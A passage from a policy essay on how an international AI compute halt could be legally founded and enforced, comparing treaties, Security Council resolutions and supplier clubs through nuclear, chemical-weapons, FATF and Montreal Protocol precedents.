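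It is harder to show that the clubs have kept anyone from getting the bomb. The political scientist Jacques Hymans compared the world's dedicated nuclear weapons projects in a 2012 article, *Botching the Bomb*. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. The slowdown coincides fairly well with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers' controls, and Hymans gives international efforts part of the credit. But he attributes most of the slowdown to the rulers behind the later projects, who tended to bully their scientists and manage them badly.

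The sample is too small to show how much of the delay export controls caused. One unusual case can greatly change an average of three projects, and the later candidates were mostly poorer countries that would have struggled anyway. But if controls account for even a third of the extra ten years, they delayed each project by about three years on average, which is a substantial gain for a club with no staff.

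In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the American political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from the second half of the twentieth century. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, particularly if they also faced a military threat. This supports the clubs' premise that access to technology matters, but it does not measure what the clubs achieved. Part of the link may also exist because governments that already wanted a bomb sought civilian help for that reason.

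R. Scott Kemp was more pessimistic. He argued that policymakers rely too heavily on restricting the market for sensitive technology, and that it is "misguided" to think most countries cannot develop nuclear arms without access to that market, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The history of the centrifuge partly supports him. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, reproduced the basic machine at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s with a small team and modest equipment.

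SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* says that the known cases of proliferation, in which diverted foreign supplies played a prominent part, all "represent export control failures." That fairly describes Pakistan and Iraq, but the known cases leave out any government that gave up because it could not get the parts. Stewart, drawing on archival evidence, thinks that regular meetings after 1977 would probably have produced common controls on the goods Pakistan was seeking. The controls might still have come too late, since Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

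The clubs probably delay determined buyers by some years and rarely stop them. The delay may also be shrinking. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) warned that nuclear firms were outsourcing production beyond the established suppliers, that trade was passing through middlemen in countries without proper controls, and that China and India would become major sellers. A three-year delay would be more than enough for a 12-month halt, but only if the controls began to work within weeks, and export controls mostly affect what a country can build later.

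### From reactors to chips

A chip club would start from a better position than the nuclear suppliers did. A few companies control the hardest steps in chipmaking, whereas several countries could build a reactor in 1975. Chips also go out of date within a few years, while a reactor can run for decades, so a country that loses access to new chips falls behind much sooner than one that loses access to new reactors.

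The size of the chip market would make a supplier club for AI hard to sustain. Hibbs puts the trade that the Nuclear Suppliers Group governs at about $15 billion a year. Nvidia alone sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2025. Governments that quarrelled over reactor contracts would face far greater pressure from their own companies over chips.

Buyers would have a weaker legal complaint than in the nuclear case, because no treaty recognises a right to buy AI chips, but their political complaint would be much the same. India's 2008 exemption from nuclear export rules would give other buyers reason to expect exceptions for the suppliers' friends.

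The nuclear suppliers' 1992 rule is a particularly useful precedent for designing a halt. To buy a new reactor, a government had to open all its nuclear plants to inspection, including those it had built itself. A chip club could similarly refuse new chips to any country that did not place all its AI compute, including chips from other sources, under the halt authority. But India refused to accept the nuclear rule for 16 years, and the suppliers then changed their terms.

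Supplier clubs have restricted sales, but none has ever switched off equipment that its members had already sold, as an AI halt would require. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 nuclear test, but the Canadian reactor that had made the plutonium for it stayed in service until 2010, apart from a long refurbishment.

Nuclear suppliers came closest to stopping a working plant at Tarapur, a power station near Mumbai that American companies had built and that depended on American enriched uranium. A 1978 US law made further supply conditional on inspections at all of India's nuclear sites, which India refused. The suppliers could have stopped the reactors by withholding fuel, but the United States agreed in 1982 to let France provide it instead, and China and Russia later did the same.

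An AI chip needs no fuel from its maker, so the club would have to create that dependence by fitting chips with modules like Buterin's, which stop the chip if it lacks a valid signature. These would be harder to get around than the fuel embargo, because no other country could supply the signature the way France supplied uranium. Governments would still face the political choice they faced over Tarapur, because someone would have to withhold the signature and accept the blame for any hospital or bank that lost its computing.

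The suppliers would also have to stop their own machines. The founders of the nuclear supplier club exempted their own weapons programmes from its rules, and COCOM's members kept for themselves everything they denied to the Soviet Union. The example order would require the United States to impose a restraint on its own companies that no supplier club has ever asked of its members.

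## Whether grave danger can justify binding states that never agreed

A Security Council resolution would bind nearly every country because UN members have promised to carry out the Council's decisions, though most made that promise long before anyone had an AI industry. A supplier club would control what outsiders could buy without needing their agreement. Only a treaty would let each state decide whether to accept the halt authority itself, and one large state could wreck the halt by refusing. Supporters of a resolution or a supplier club therefore need to show that a danger can be grave enough to justify overriding a state's refusal.

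### What consent protects

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the rules binding on states come from their own free will. On this view, a state may do anything that no rule forbids, and it takes on new duties mainly by accepting them. The rule that a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it rests on the same idea.

The traditional justification for requiring a state's consent is sovereign equality. The UN Charter treats China and Fiji as equals in law, and they would stop being equals if one could write rules for the other. Consent also supports self-government. If Brazil's congress ratified a halt treaty, Brazilian voters could remove the politicians who had agreed to it, but they could not remove the members of a Security Council on which Brazil had no seat, or the trade ministers of the chip-making states. The self-government argument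 is strong for democracies but weak for dictatorships, whose refusals are poor evidence of what their people want.

Finally, a weak state has few defences against a strong one besides the right to refuse. This also worried José Alvarez, who objected that Council legislation bypasses treaties. His *Hegemonic International Law Revisited* (2003) takes its main term from another American lawyer, Detlev Vagts. Hegemonic international law is a dominant power's use of international law for its own ends, which it can do without breaking that law. *The Resurgence of Hegemonic International Law* gives Resolution 1373 as an example, because the Council's most powerful members shaped it and every UN member had to obey it.

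Alvarez points to the Council's lists of suspected terrorists, whose assets every government had to freeze. By August 2002 the lists named about 200 people. The United States had proposed the vast majority of them, and there were complaints that it had not explained its criteria. From that December a government could release money for a listed person's food or medical care, but only if it notified a Council committee and the committee did not object within 48 hours. Alvarez also cites reports that the campaign for a Council vote on invading Iraq included economic and other threats against even the Council's least powerful members.

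This evidence makes it hard to treat nine Council votes as nine free judgements. It applies only imperfectly to a halt, though, because the dominant power in AI would lose the most chips. The abuse to fear is a selective halt that stops the dominant power's rivals but spares its own military or favoured companies.

### The case against requiring it

In *Against Consent*, the American lawyer Guzman (2012) accepts that consent is valuable but thinks international law relies on it far too much. He answers three arguments for consent.

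Some defenders of requiring consent say that states obey only the rules they have accepted. Guzman replies that a rule requiring people to breathe oxygen would achieve perfect compliance and no good, whereas the ban on war crimes is worth having even though combatants violate it in nearly every war. Consent also doesn't guarantee compliance. Developing countries accepted strict rules on patents and copyright to join the World Trade Organization, and many then complied badly. The war-crimes comparison is weaker for an AI halt, because a ban on war crimes does some good if half the world's armies respect it, but a halt might do almost none if one country with a fifth of the chips ignored it.

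Others say that rules without consent are illegitimate. Yet no country requires unanimity for its own laws, and most people would think it undemocratic to let any small group block them. Samantha Besson, another international lawyer, notes that domestic legal theory no longer treats consent as the source of law's authority. But the domestic comparison is imperfect, because citizens who lose a vote took part in it and may win the next, while a state outside the Security Council or the supplier club has no vote.

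The third argument is that unanimity keeps out harmful rules, since no state would agree to its own loss. Guzman answers that if every state must consent, the only rules that can pass are Pareto improvements, which make somebody better off and nobody worse off. One loser can therefore block a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, in which the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if the rule would greatly benefit everyone else.

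### One holdout among 191 states

Suppose 191 states have AI industries. If even one of them carries on for the next year, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every state loses 1,000 units. If they all stop, there is no danger. Each state would lose 20 units by stopping, and a state that carried on alone would gain a lead worth 90 units.

| | Each of 190 states | The last state | World total |
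|---|---|---|---|
| All carry on | −100 | −100 | −19,100 |
| 190 stop and one carries on | −120 | −10 | −22,810 |
| All stop | −20 | −20 | −3,820 |

Once the other 190 states have stopped, the last state does 10 units better by carrying on, and each of the others does 100 units worse. They have given up the benefits of carrying on and still face the whole risk. They would have done better to carry on too, so a halt with one holdout is likely to collapse.

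A halt is still possible in this case even if every state must consent. If the 190 states promise to stop only when everybody does, the last state can no longer have the lead to itself. It loses 100 along with everyone else if it refuses and 20 if it joins, so it should join. A treaty can set this up by entering into force only once every state has joined, although states will be tempted to cheat again as soon as the halt begins.

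The harder case is a government that doubts the danger. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, it expects to lose 10 units if all states carry on and 20 if all stop, so it will not join even a conditional treaty. It might also be right. With these figures, a halt is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2 per cent, so if the risk is 1 per cent, blocking the halt would leave everyone better off.

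The others could pay the doubter to join. Eleven units would be enough, or less than 0.06 from each. But together they stand to gain up to 15,200, so the doubter has reason to ask for far more, and other states have reason to pretend to doubt. Guzman adds that bargaining gets harder as the number of parties grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the world's first general trade agreement in the 1940s. By 2012 its successor organisation had 153 members, and the round of talks they had begun in 2001 showed no sign of ending.

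The case for overriding consent is therefore strongest when there is no time to bargain and there is good evidence that the doubting state is wrong. Even then, Guzman wants states to give more weight to soft law, the non-binding standards and rulings that international organisations and tribunals produce. He does not propose a body that can give orders. A halt by soft law would be a recommendation that the doubting state could ignore.

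### Consent and legitimacy

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Buchanan and the political scientist Keohane argue that state consent is neither sufficient nor necessary for an institution to have the right to rule. It is not sufficient because a government that violates its own people's rights has no legitimacy to pass on. Even a democracy's consent may give an institution little legitimacy if staying out would harm the country too much, as they think is true of weak states and the World Trade Organization. A country that accepted a halt authority because it could not otherwise buy chips would be in the same position.

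Buchanan and Keohane also don't think every state's consent is necessary, because that would give tyrannies a veto over valuable institutions. Some object that the veto protects weak states. Buchanan and Keohane reply that weak states are a majority in multilateral institutions, and that powerful states threaten them more when acting outside such institutions. This reply suits a conference where every state has one vote, but it is weak for a Security Council of 15 or a club of five chip-making states, where most weak countries would have no seat.

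They still presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, though a few such countries may refuse without making it illegitimate. For instance, a democracy fighting an unjust war could not make a body that existed to restrain such wars illegitimate merely by opposing it. By this standard, refusals from India, Brazil and Japan together would count heavily against a halt authority's legitimacy, while China's would count for little. But a halt could survive without Brazil and not without China, so the countries whose consent matters most for legitimacy are partly different from those whose consent makes a halt work.

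If states relaxed the requirement of consent, they might not replace it with majority rule. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch 2014) looked for a move away from consent in competition law, climate change and terrorist financing. It found that international law had kept much of its consensual character, but that states increasingly worked around it through informal bodies and unilateral action, where some states clearly rank above others. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch*, point out that Krisch mainly describes this change and does not set out to judge it. His finding is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that weaker consent will lead to stronger common institutions. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023, which a few governments coordinated through an unpublished understanding, closely fit the pattern he describes.

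### From "stop" to "obey us"

Suppose every government accepts that the danger is real and that most AI chips should stop for a year. Two bodies offer to run the halt. A Security Council authority orders every state to cut its compute by 90 per cent, while a supplier club orders outsiders to cut by 95 per cent and its own members by 50. Both cite the same danger, so Brazil cannot work out from the danger alone which to obey. Buchanan and Keohane make the general point that those concerned must agree both that some institution is needed and that this particular one deserves support.

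An authority also needs governments to comply when they disagree with it. Buchanan and Keohane call a reason to comply "content-independent" if it holds whatever one thinks of the particular rule, as when members follow a club's rules because they agreed to. Danger is not a reason of this kind. If India's scientists conclude in the sixth month of a halt that the threat has passed, the argument from danger no longer gives India a reason to keep its chips off, whereas a treaty it had joined would still oblige it to.

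Grave danger might give a halt authority legitimacy even over states that never agreed to it. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds, roughly because of the good they do, even if they are not democratic and did not arise from free and fair agreement. If governments that followed a halt authority made fewer fatal mistakes than governments that each judged for themselves, they would have reason to follow it when in doubt. But they would need evidence that the authority judges well, and a body that states created in the week after an accident would have no record to examine.

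### Who declares the emergency

In January 1992 the Security Council's members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability had become threats to peace and security. According to Ahrnens, one critic called this a "coup d'état" against the General Assembly, which had handled such matters until then. Alvarez notes that the Council decides for itself what counts as such a threat.

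Fear also makes other measures easier to pass. One scholar whom Alvarez cites suggests that the United States used the fear after September 2001 to obtain measures that states would not have accepted in a treaty. Resolution 1373 took much of its text from the treaty on terrorist financing but gave less weight to the rights of accused people. In an AI emergency, the founders might similarly keep the shutdown order from an existing draft and drop the appeals procedure.

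The size of the danger makes this problem worse. In the example above, suppose there is only a one-in-five chance that the 10 per cent estimate is right, and otherwise no danger. The overall risk is then 2 per cent, and the halt just breaks even. A larger catastrophe would justify a halt on still weaker evidence. This reasoning is sound, but it means that whoever declares the emergency only has to make a small chance of disaster plausible. A government with secret evidence and a rival it wants to slow down could often do that.

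Skordas (2007), in *Hegemonic Intervention as Legitimate Use of Force*, is much less troubled by powerful states acting first. He argues that the international community confers legitimacy on a dominant state's use of force even when it appears illegal, and he links this to a "world risk society" in which indiscriminate violence across borders is a lasting danger. States might likewise accept a halt imposed by a chip suppliers' club once it had plainly prevented a disaster. But their acceptance would come too late to guide the decision, and it would be hard to prove that a disaster would otherwise have happened. A lasting danger is also a poor justification for emergency powers that are meant to be temporary.

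### Risk without permission

A state that builds dangerous AI exposes other countries to catastrophe without their consent, so it has little ground to complain that a halt would bind it without its own. In the numerical example, the holdout imposes an expected loss of 100 units on each of 190 countries that never agreed to bear it.

Guzman's example of river pollution explains why the law seems to favour a state that refuses to agree. A country upstream pollutes a river and harms a country downstream. If no rule forbids the pollution, the polluter can continue until someone persuades or pays it to stop. Requiring consent therefore protects the polluter's freedom more than the victim's safety.

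International law gives some protection to states harmed by activity in another state. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farms in the United States. It declared that no state may use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. A forecast of harm from superintelligent AI would be hard to prove to that standard. The tribunal also had power over Canada only because Canada had agreed to the arbitration.

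The counterclaim is still a good answer to a government that is racing to build superintelligence and invokes its sovereignty. It works less well against a country whose chips run only hospital software and translation services, because those chips add little to the danger, yet the example order would stop nine-tenths of them. This argument alone could justify halting large training runs everywhere, but an authority would need a further reason to switch off ordinary services, such as proof that operators could quickly start using the same chips for training.

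A state that is endangered by others does not thereby gain a right to govern them. Nuclear-armed states impose a risk of nuclear war on Mexico, which never agreed to it, but few people conclude that Mexico may order them to disarm. Mexico may protest and refuse to sell them anything they need for their weapons. A supplier club's refusal to sell new chips is closest to this kind of self-protection, while controlling chips that buyers already own goes well beyond it.

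Grave danger can justify briefly overriding some states' refusal to agree, especially when their own projects create the danger. It is a much weaker justification for a permanent body with power over everyone's computing.

### Limits on an authority that did not ask

Asada wanted states to agree on conditions before the Security Council legislated again. Such conditions matter more for an authority with power over a whole industry than they did for Resolution 1540. Good conditions would limit what other states could do to an excluded state, though it would still have no vote.

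An expiry date would require the founders to seek consent again. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could periodically reaffirm the treaty behind an institution to keep their consent current. Powers without a clear end tend to grow. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher* argues that the law of self-defence became more permissive, and more useful to strong states, as its time limits weakened. Alvarez recounts in *Derecho internacional contemporáneo* (2009) that in 2003 American government lawyers defended the invasion of Iraq mainly on the basis of the Security Council's action against Iraq 12 years earlier.

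A treaty, a resolution or a set of export rules could include an end date, but the hardware would need one too. Under Buterin's scheme, a chip stops when the signatures stop, so every chip with a module would shut down if the authority expired and stopped signing. To prevent this, the maker would have to set a date in the module after which the chip could run without signatures, and do so before the chip left the factory.

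A narrow mandate would let the authority act only against specified dangers and forbid it to use chips as leverage in trade disputes. A treaty could allow the International Court of Justice to rule on whether an order went too far. The Security Council could put the same limits in a resolution but later vote to change them. A club would offer the least protection against misuse, since any member's trade ministry could add a condition to its licences at any time.

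States bound by a halt also need to know the reasons for it. *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter* records that Nepal called the Council's decision-making "opaque and exclusive" in the 2004 debate on Resolution 1540. Peters, in *Power, Procedures, and Periphery*, discusses Devika Hovell's argument that the Council acts as a trustee for the international community, with duties to inform, consult, give reasons and account for itself. Published reasons also help courts review the Council's decisions. Alvarez observed that courts had little to review in the terrorist listings because the Council published no justification for them.

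Some of the evidence about AI might be too dangerous to publish, such as a method for making a model escape its controls. The founders could instead let an independent scientific panel examine it and publish a finding. A treaty could make a halt order invalid without such a finding, and the Security Council could require one in the founding resolution. A supplier club could promise the same, but buyers who already suspect such clubs of being cartels could not enforce the promise.

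Applying the rules equally to the founders would do the most to answer Alvarez, but it would be difficult under all three foundings. If every state had to give up 90 percent of its AI chips, a country with 1,000 would keep 100, which might not be enough to run its hospitals, so a fair rule might exempt very small stocks. The founders of a treaty could write such a rule and bind themselves to it, if the most powerful states would still ratify. The Council could write it too, but its permanent members could block any attempt to enforce it against themselves. Russia repeatedly vetoed resolutions about its own military activities in Ukraine, as Peters recounts in *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto*.

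A club's members would have to pass laws restricting their own companies, and each could repeal its law on its own. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would bind them more tightly, but a state that makes the chips could make some for itself without the signature-checking modules. Outsiders would need inspectors in its factories to find out.

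## Combining the three routes

A halt authority might draw its powers from more than one of these routes. A treaty body could turn to the Security Council when a state breaks the rules. A supplier club could spread its standards until the Council endorsed them, and a treaty could bar its members from trading with states that stay out. Governments have tried each of these combinations, though never for anything that required the founders to give up as much as an AI halt would.

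### Treaty bodies that report to the Council

The IAEA's founding treaty, its 1956 Statute, links the agency to the Security Council. If inspectors find that a country has broken its inspection agreement, the Director General takes the matter to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board calls on the country to remedy the breach and reports it to the Council. The Board can act by a simple majority, and no state has a veto there.

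The country agreed to inspections, and as a UN member it agreed to obey the Council. It does not have to agree to the report or to what the Council does next.

| State | Board's report | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 | Called on it to admit inspectors, but imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after its first nuclear test |
| Libya | March 2004 | Welcomed its decision to give up its weapons programmes |
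| Iran | February 2006 | Ordered it to stop enriching uranium in July and imposed sanctions in December |
| Syria | June 2011 | Nothing |

The Iranian case went furthest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment, so the Board had asked Iran to suspend it voluntarily. The Council then made suspension a legal duty, so together the two bodies imposed what the treaty alone could not. Similarly, a treaty body with power only over AI training could report a country to the Council, which could order a much wider shutdown there.

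But the process was slow, and Iran did not obey. The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the first sanctions came 15 months later, by which time the example order would have expired.

The Board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the Security Council over a suspected secret reactor, with China and Russia voting against. They could not stop the report, but either could have vetoed action by the Council, which took none.

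Scher and colleagues include a similar link in the MIRI draft. Their Executive Council could take serious violations to the Security Council, and parties would normally appeal to it before using force. This adds little protection against the two strongest members, the United States and China, because both would have to agree before the Executive Council could find a violation, and each could veto the Security Council's response.

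### Syria's chemical weapons

A treaty body and the Security Council worked together much faster in 2013. On 21 August rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. The rest took less than three weeks:

1. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a disarmament plan. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day, with effect from 14 October.
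2. On 27 September the 41 states on the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) adopted a timetable for destroying the weapons. They acted by consensus.
3. Later that day the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which decided that Syria must follow the timetable.
4. On 1 October the inspectors reached Damascus.

The Council attached the OPCW's timetable to its own resolution, so it did not have to write technical rules. The resolution also bound Syria 17 days before the convention formally did. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

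A halt authority could copy this sequence. Its technical staff would set out how much computing each country must switch off, its members would approve the plan, and the Council would extend it to states outside the treaty. The resolution could bind India even if India had not joined, but it could bind a permanent member only if that member chose not to veto it.

Syria also shows how the combination can break down. It had hidden part of its arsenal, and its forces went on using chemical weapons. In Resolution 2118 the Council had promised measures under Chapter VII if Syria disobeyed, but Russia vetoed them. In November 2017 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW investigation into who was responsible for the attacks, which ended it. The convention's members then acted without the Council, voting 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the OPCW name those responsible and suspending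 Syria's voting rights in 2021. If the Council alone had created the inspectorate, as it did for Iraq, nobody could have continued the work after the veto.

Syria's consent was doubtful because it joined the convention under the threat of strikes that the Council had not authorised. It could have called its accession void on that ground, but never did. In March 2025, after rebels had overthrown President Bashar al-Assad, the new government's foreign minister went to The Hague and promised to destroy whatever remained of the chemical weapons programme. That promise partly repairs the original consent, because the new government could have left the convention on 90 days' notice and chose to stay. But it also wanted other countries to lift their sanctions, so it too was under pressure.

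### A club whose standards spread

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began as a small club and now sets rules for nearly every country. The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created it in July 1989 to keep drug money out of banks. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force 30 Years* (2019), it started with 16 members: the seven governments, the European Commission and eight other rich countries. Without signing a treaty, they agreed in less than a year on 40 Recommendations, which set out the laws and controls a country needs to detect and punish money laundering.

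At first FATF's members checked only one another. In 2000 they began to examine non-members and publish a list of those they judged uncooperative. Officials from member governments compared each country's laws with 25 criteria, sent it a draft report and met its representatives. The members then decided whether to list it. FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative* records that they examined 47 countries and territories and listed 23, 15 in 2000 and eight in 2001. By October 2006 they had removed all of them from the list.

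The task force cannot fine anybody. A listing works because banks elsewhere ask more questions about payments from the listed country, charge more to handle them, or stop doing business there. FATF (2001) reported that eight months after the first list came out, seven jurisdictions had passed most or all of the laws they lacked. *The Bankers' Blacklist* (Morse 2021) also found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime faster than similar unlisted countries.

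Passing a law is easier than putting it into practice, as experience with Resolution 1540 had already shown. Myanmar was the last country to leave the original list, and it is now on its successor. In October 2026 the task force kept Myanmar there with Iran and North Korea, and removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from a milder list (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). Vietnam stayed on the milder list with a warning about its slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

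#### From the club to the Council

The Security Council took up FATF's Recommendations 16 years after the club began. Resolution 1617 of July 2005, on sanctions against al-Qaida and the Taliban, "strongly urges" all UN members to implement them. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Sanctions Against Al-Qaida, Taliban* (2005) records that the vote was unanimous and that the meeting lasted two minutes. The resolution invoked Chapter VII, but the Recommendations remained legally voluntary because the Council had only urged states to implement them. FATF still called the vote a formal endorsement.

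In March 2019, almost 30 years after the task force was founded, the Council went further with Resolution 2462, which again urged every country to follow the Recommendations. According to the task force's president at the time, it also turned one of them into binding law, the principle that states must criminalise all types of terrorist financing. A club that tried to reach the whole world this way would be too slow for an AI emergency.

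The Philippines held an elected seat on the Council in 2005. Its ambassador had told the Council a year earlier that those who are bound should be heard. The task force had listed the country in 2001 and removed it only in February 2005. Five months later, the Philippines voted to urge the same standards on everyone else. It may have come to believe in them, or it may have seen no reason to offend the people who had just taken it off the list, and the vote alone can't show which.

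#### Acceptance under pressure

Israel and Russia are the task force's favourite examples. Both were on the first list, reformed, and became members, Russia in 2003 and Israel in 2018. The head of Israel's delegation credited the organisation's "ongoing monitoring and pressure" with transforming her country's laws. She was writing for the task force's own anniversary book, but Israel did gain a vote on future rules.

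Most countries never got a full seat on the task force. By 2019 it had 38 members, two of them regional organisations, while its wider network covered 205 countries and territories. The rest belong to nine regional bodies, which attend its meetings as associates. Jason Sharman, an Australian political scientist, argued in a 2008 article that developing countries had adopted these policies largely because of coercion, imitation and competition for investment, despite little evidence that the policies worked. If he is right, near-universal adoption is poor evidence that countries consented.

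The task force became fairer under pressure from outsiders. In 2002 the International Monetary Fund, most of whose members did not belong to the task force, agreed to help assess countries for a trial period, on condition that the task force start no new round of listings during that time. Listing now depends mainly on assessments that members undergo too. A country qualifies for review if, for example, it falls short on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations. Members such as Turkey and South Africa have since spent time on the milder list. No G7 country has, although a 2016 assessment found that the United States did not comply with the standard on identifying who owns companies. Under the published rules, one such failure is not enough for a listing, but a small country on the list may still doubt that the threshold was chosen fairly.

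A chip club could use the same method before any emergency by publishing standards for registering chips and for giving governments the legal power to switch them off, and listing countries that fell short. Banks and insurers would treat a data centre in a listed country as a risky investment. A list would be of little use during the halt itself, because eight months of pressure persuaded only about half of the first 15 countries even to pass laws.

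### A treaty that restricts trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined the consent of a treaty with some of the force of a supplier club. Its members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in refrigerators and spray cans, and to limit trade with countries that had not joined. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from outsiders. From 1993 they also could not sell CFCs to outsiders or import refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them.

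The protocol imposed no duties on outsiders, because members restricted only their own trade. But each new member left outsiders with fewer places to buy and sell. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of these restrictions was central to the protocol's success, and that it worked so well that members rarely had to carry it out.

To apply the same logic to chips, suppose a country would gain 30 units by continuing to run its chips during a halt, and would lose 50 if it could buy no new ones afterwards. Suppose also that the loss is proportional to the share of supply that the treaty's members control. If they control 90 per cent, the country would lose 45 by staying out, so it should join. If outside factories and smugglers can provide 45 per cent, it would lose only 27.5 and does better by refusing. The trade threat therefore depends heavily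 on whether China is a member.

The Montreal Protocol grew from about 30 parties in January 1989 to include every UN member state by September 2009, and it now has 198 parties. Taiwan could not join but cut its CFCs anyway, largely to protect its exports. Countries joined partly because of trade, but also because chemical companies had substitutes to sell, which kept the cost of joining low. No substitute exists for the computing that an AI halt would remove.

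#### How India and China changed the terms

India and China stayed out at first. They used few CFCs but expected to need many refrigerators, and they objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. In London in 1990, the members created a fund to help developing countries replace CFCs. It had 160 million dollars for its first three years, with another 80 million to follow if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

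Both countries joined under the threat of trade limits, but they had also won better terms by refusing at first. Developing countries with low consumption could already delay the cuts by ten years, and they then gained an equal share of the seats on the committee that runs the fund. The two countries' acceptance therefore means more than a listed country's acceptance of the task force's Recommendations, most of which it had no chance to negotiate.

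The protocol also let members exempt a non-member from the trade limits if that country showed it was following the rules. This makes the threat of trade limits much easier to defend, because members were punishing damage to the ozone layer rather than the refusal to sign.

### The MIRI draft's treatment of outsiders

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes considerably further than the Montreal Protocol. Sales of AI chips between parties are normally approved, but sales to outsiders of the chips, or of the machines that make them, are normally refused. Even ordinary chips need authorisation if they are fairly modern, which would cover the processors in phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues add that parties could also stop outsiders from renting AI chips or using AI models over the internet.

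A post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team explains how this should enlarge the coalition. Countries that join would share the members' computing clusters for beneficial uses. Poorer ones would get technical help, and the founders would pay for most of the monitoring early on, when it costs most. Countries that stay out would face bans on their AI services and limits on the raw materials their industry needs. The team worries that AI companies and researchers would otherwise move to places without restrictions, so parties would have to stop their citizens from assisting banned research abroad.

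If trade pressure failed, the parties could turn to sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans, and finally to sabotage or military force. They would promise not to treat one another's proportionate attacks as aggression, but the promise would bind only the parties. A state that had not joined and whose data centre was attacked would keep its full rights under the UN Charter, which bans the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The draft relies on self-defence to justify such attacks, but few governments accept that self-defence covers a danger that may be years away.

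The draft has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that follow its rules. Suppose Brazil banned large training runs but would not let American and Chinese inspectors approve its smaller ones. As a non-member, it would by default be refused chips. The members could make an exception, but the draft sets no standard Brazil could meet to qualify for one. A country in that position would be right to suspect that the members wanted it to submit to their authority as well as limit its training runs.

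#### Six stages

Scher and colleagues describe one way the agreement might come about, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and talking to other governments.
2. They set up secure channels, tell each other each year about their most consequential systems, and give notice of very large training runs. Other countries start to disclose information voluntarily.
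3. The two lead negotiations on binding limits and test ways to verify them, while other countries make commitments on safety.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds it safely.

Other governments are involved from the first stage, but mostly to observe arrangements that Washington and Beijing have already tried on each other. The reporting forms the two devise in the second stage would become the model for everyone. This would save time, but the main choices would be hard to reopen once Brazil or India came to negotiate.

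For a 12-month halt, the founders could perhaps begin with two members, the United States and China. The drafters estimate that an agreement between those two alone would hold for a couple of years before another country caught up. But the two had only about 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's sample, so to meet the example order while everyone else kept running, they would have to switch off every chip they owned.

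### Which should come first

Founders could start with a supplier club and turn it into a treaty, or start with a treaty and later ask the Security Council to back it.

| Body | Early membership | Later membership |
|---|---|---|
| FATF | 16 in 1989, 28 by 1992 | 38 in 2019, with 205 in its network |
| Montreal Protocol | About 30 in 1989 | 198 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 87 in 1997 | 190 with Syria in 2013, 193 now |

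All three grew, so the numbers alone do not support either order. The club's role as a source of rules grew much faster than its voting membership.

A club is quicker to start. The task force had its standards nine months after its founding, but it never became a treaty organization. Once outsiders follow a club's rules, its members have little reason to renegotiate them.

The IAEA is a better example of a club that became a treaty organisation. Eight countries, led by the United States and including the main Western suppliers of uranium, drafted its Statute in 1954 and 1955. They then brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. In the autumn of 1956 a conference of 81 states debated the text, changed some of the inspection rules and adopted it unanimously. Latecomers could therefore influence the text before it bound anyone.

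The IAEA's founders still kept an advantage. Its Statute reserves seats on the Board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the outgoing Board chooses them. In 1999 the members approved an enlargement from 35 seats to 43, but it has not taken effect because too few have ratified it. Countries that accept founding terms hoping to improve them later will probably have to wait.

Starting with a treaty is slower, but much of the work is then done before an emergency. The Security Council voted only 13 days after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, because inspectors, definitions and procedures for destroying the weapons already existed. A halt treaty with a working staff could let the Council act as quickly, though its weak point is still that a permanent member could veto the resolution at the last step.

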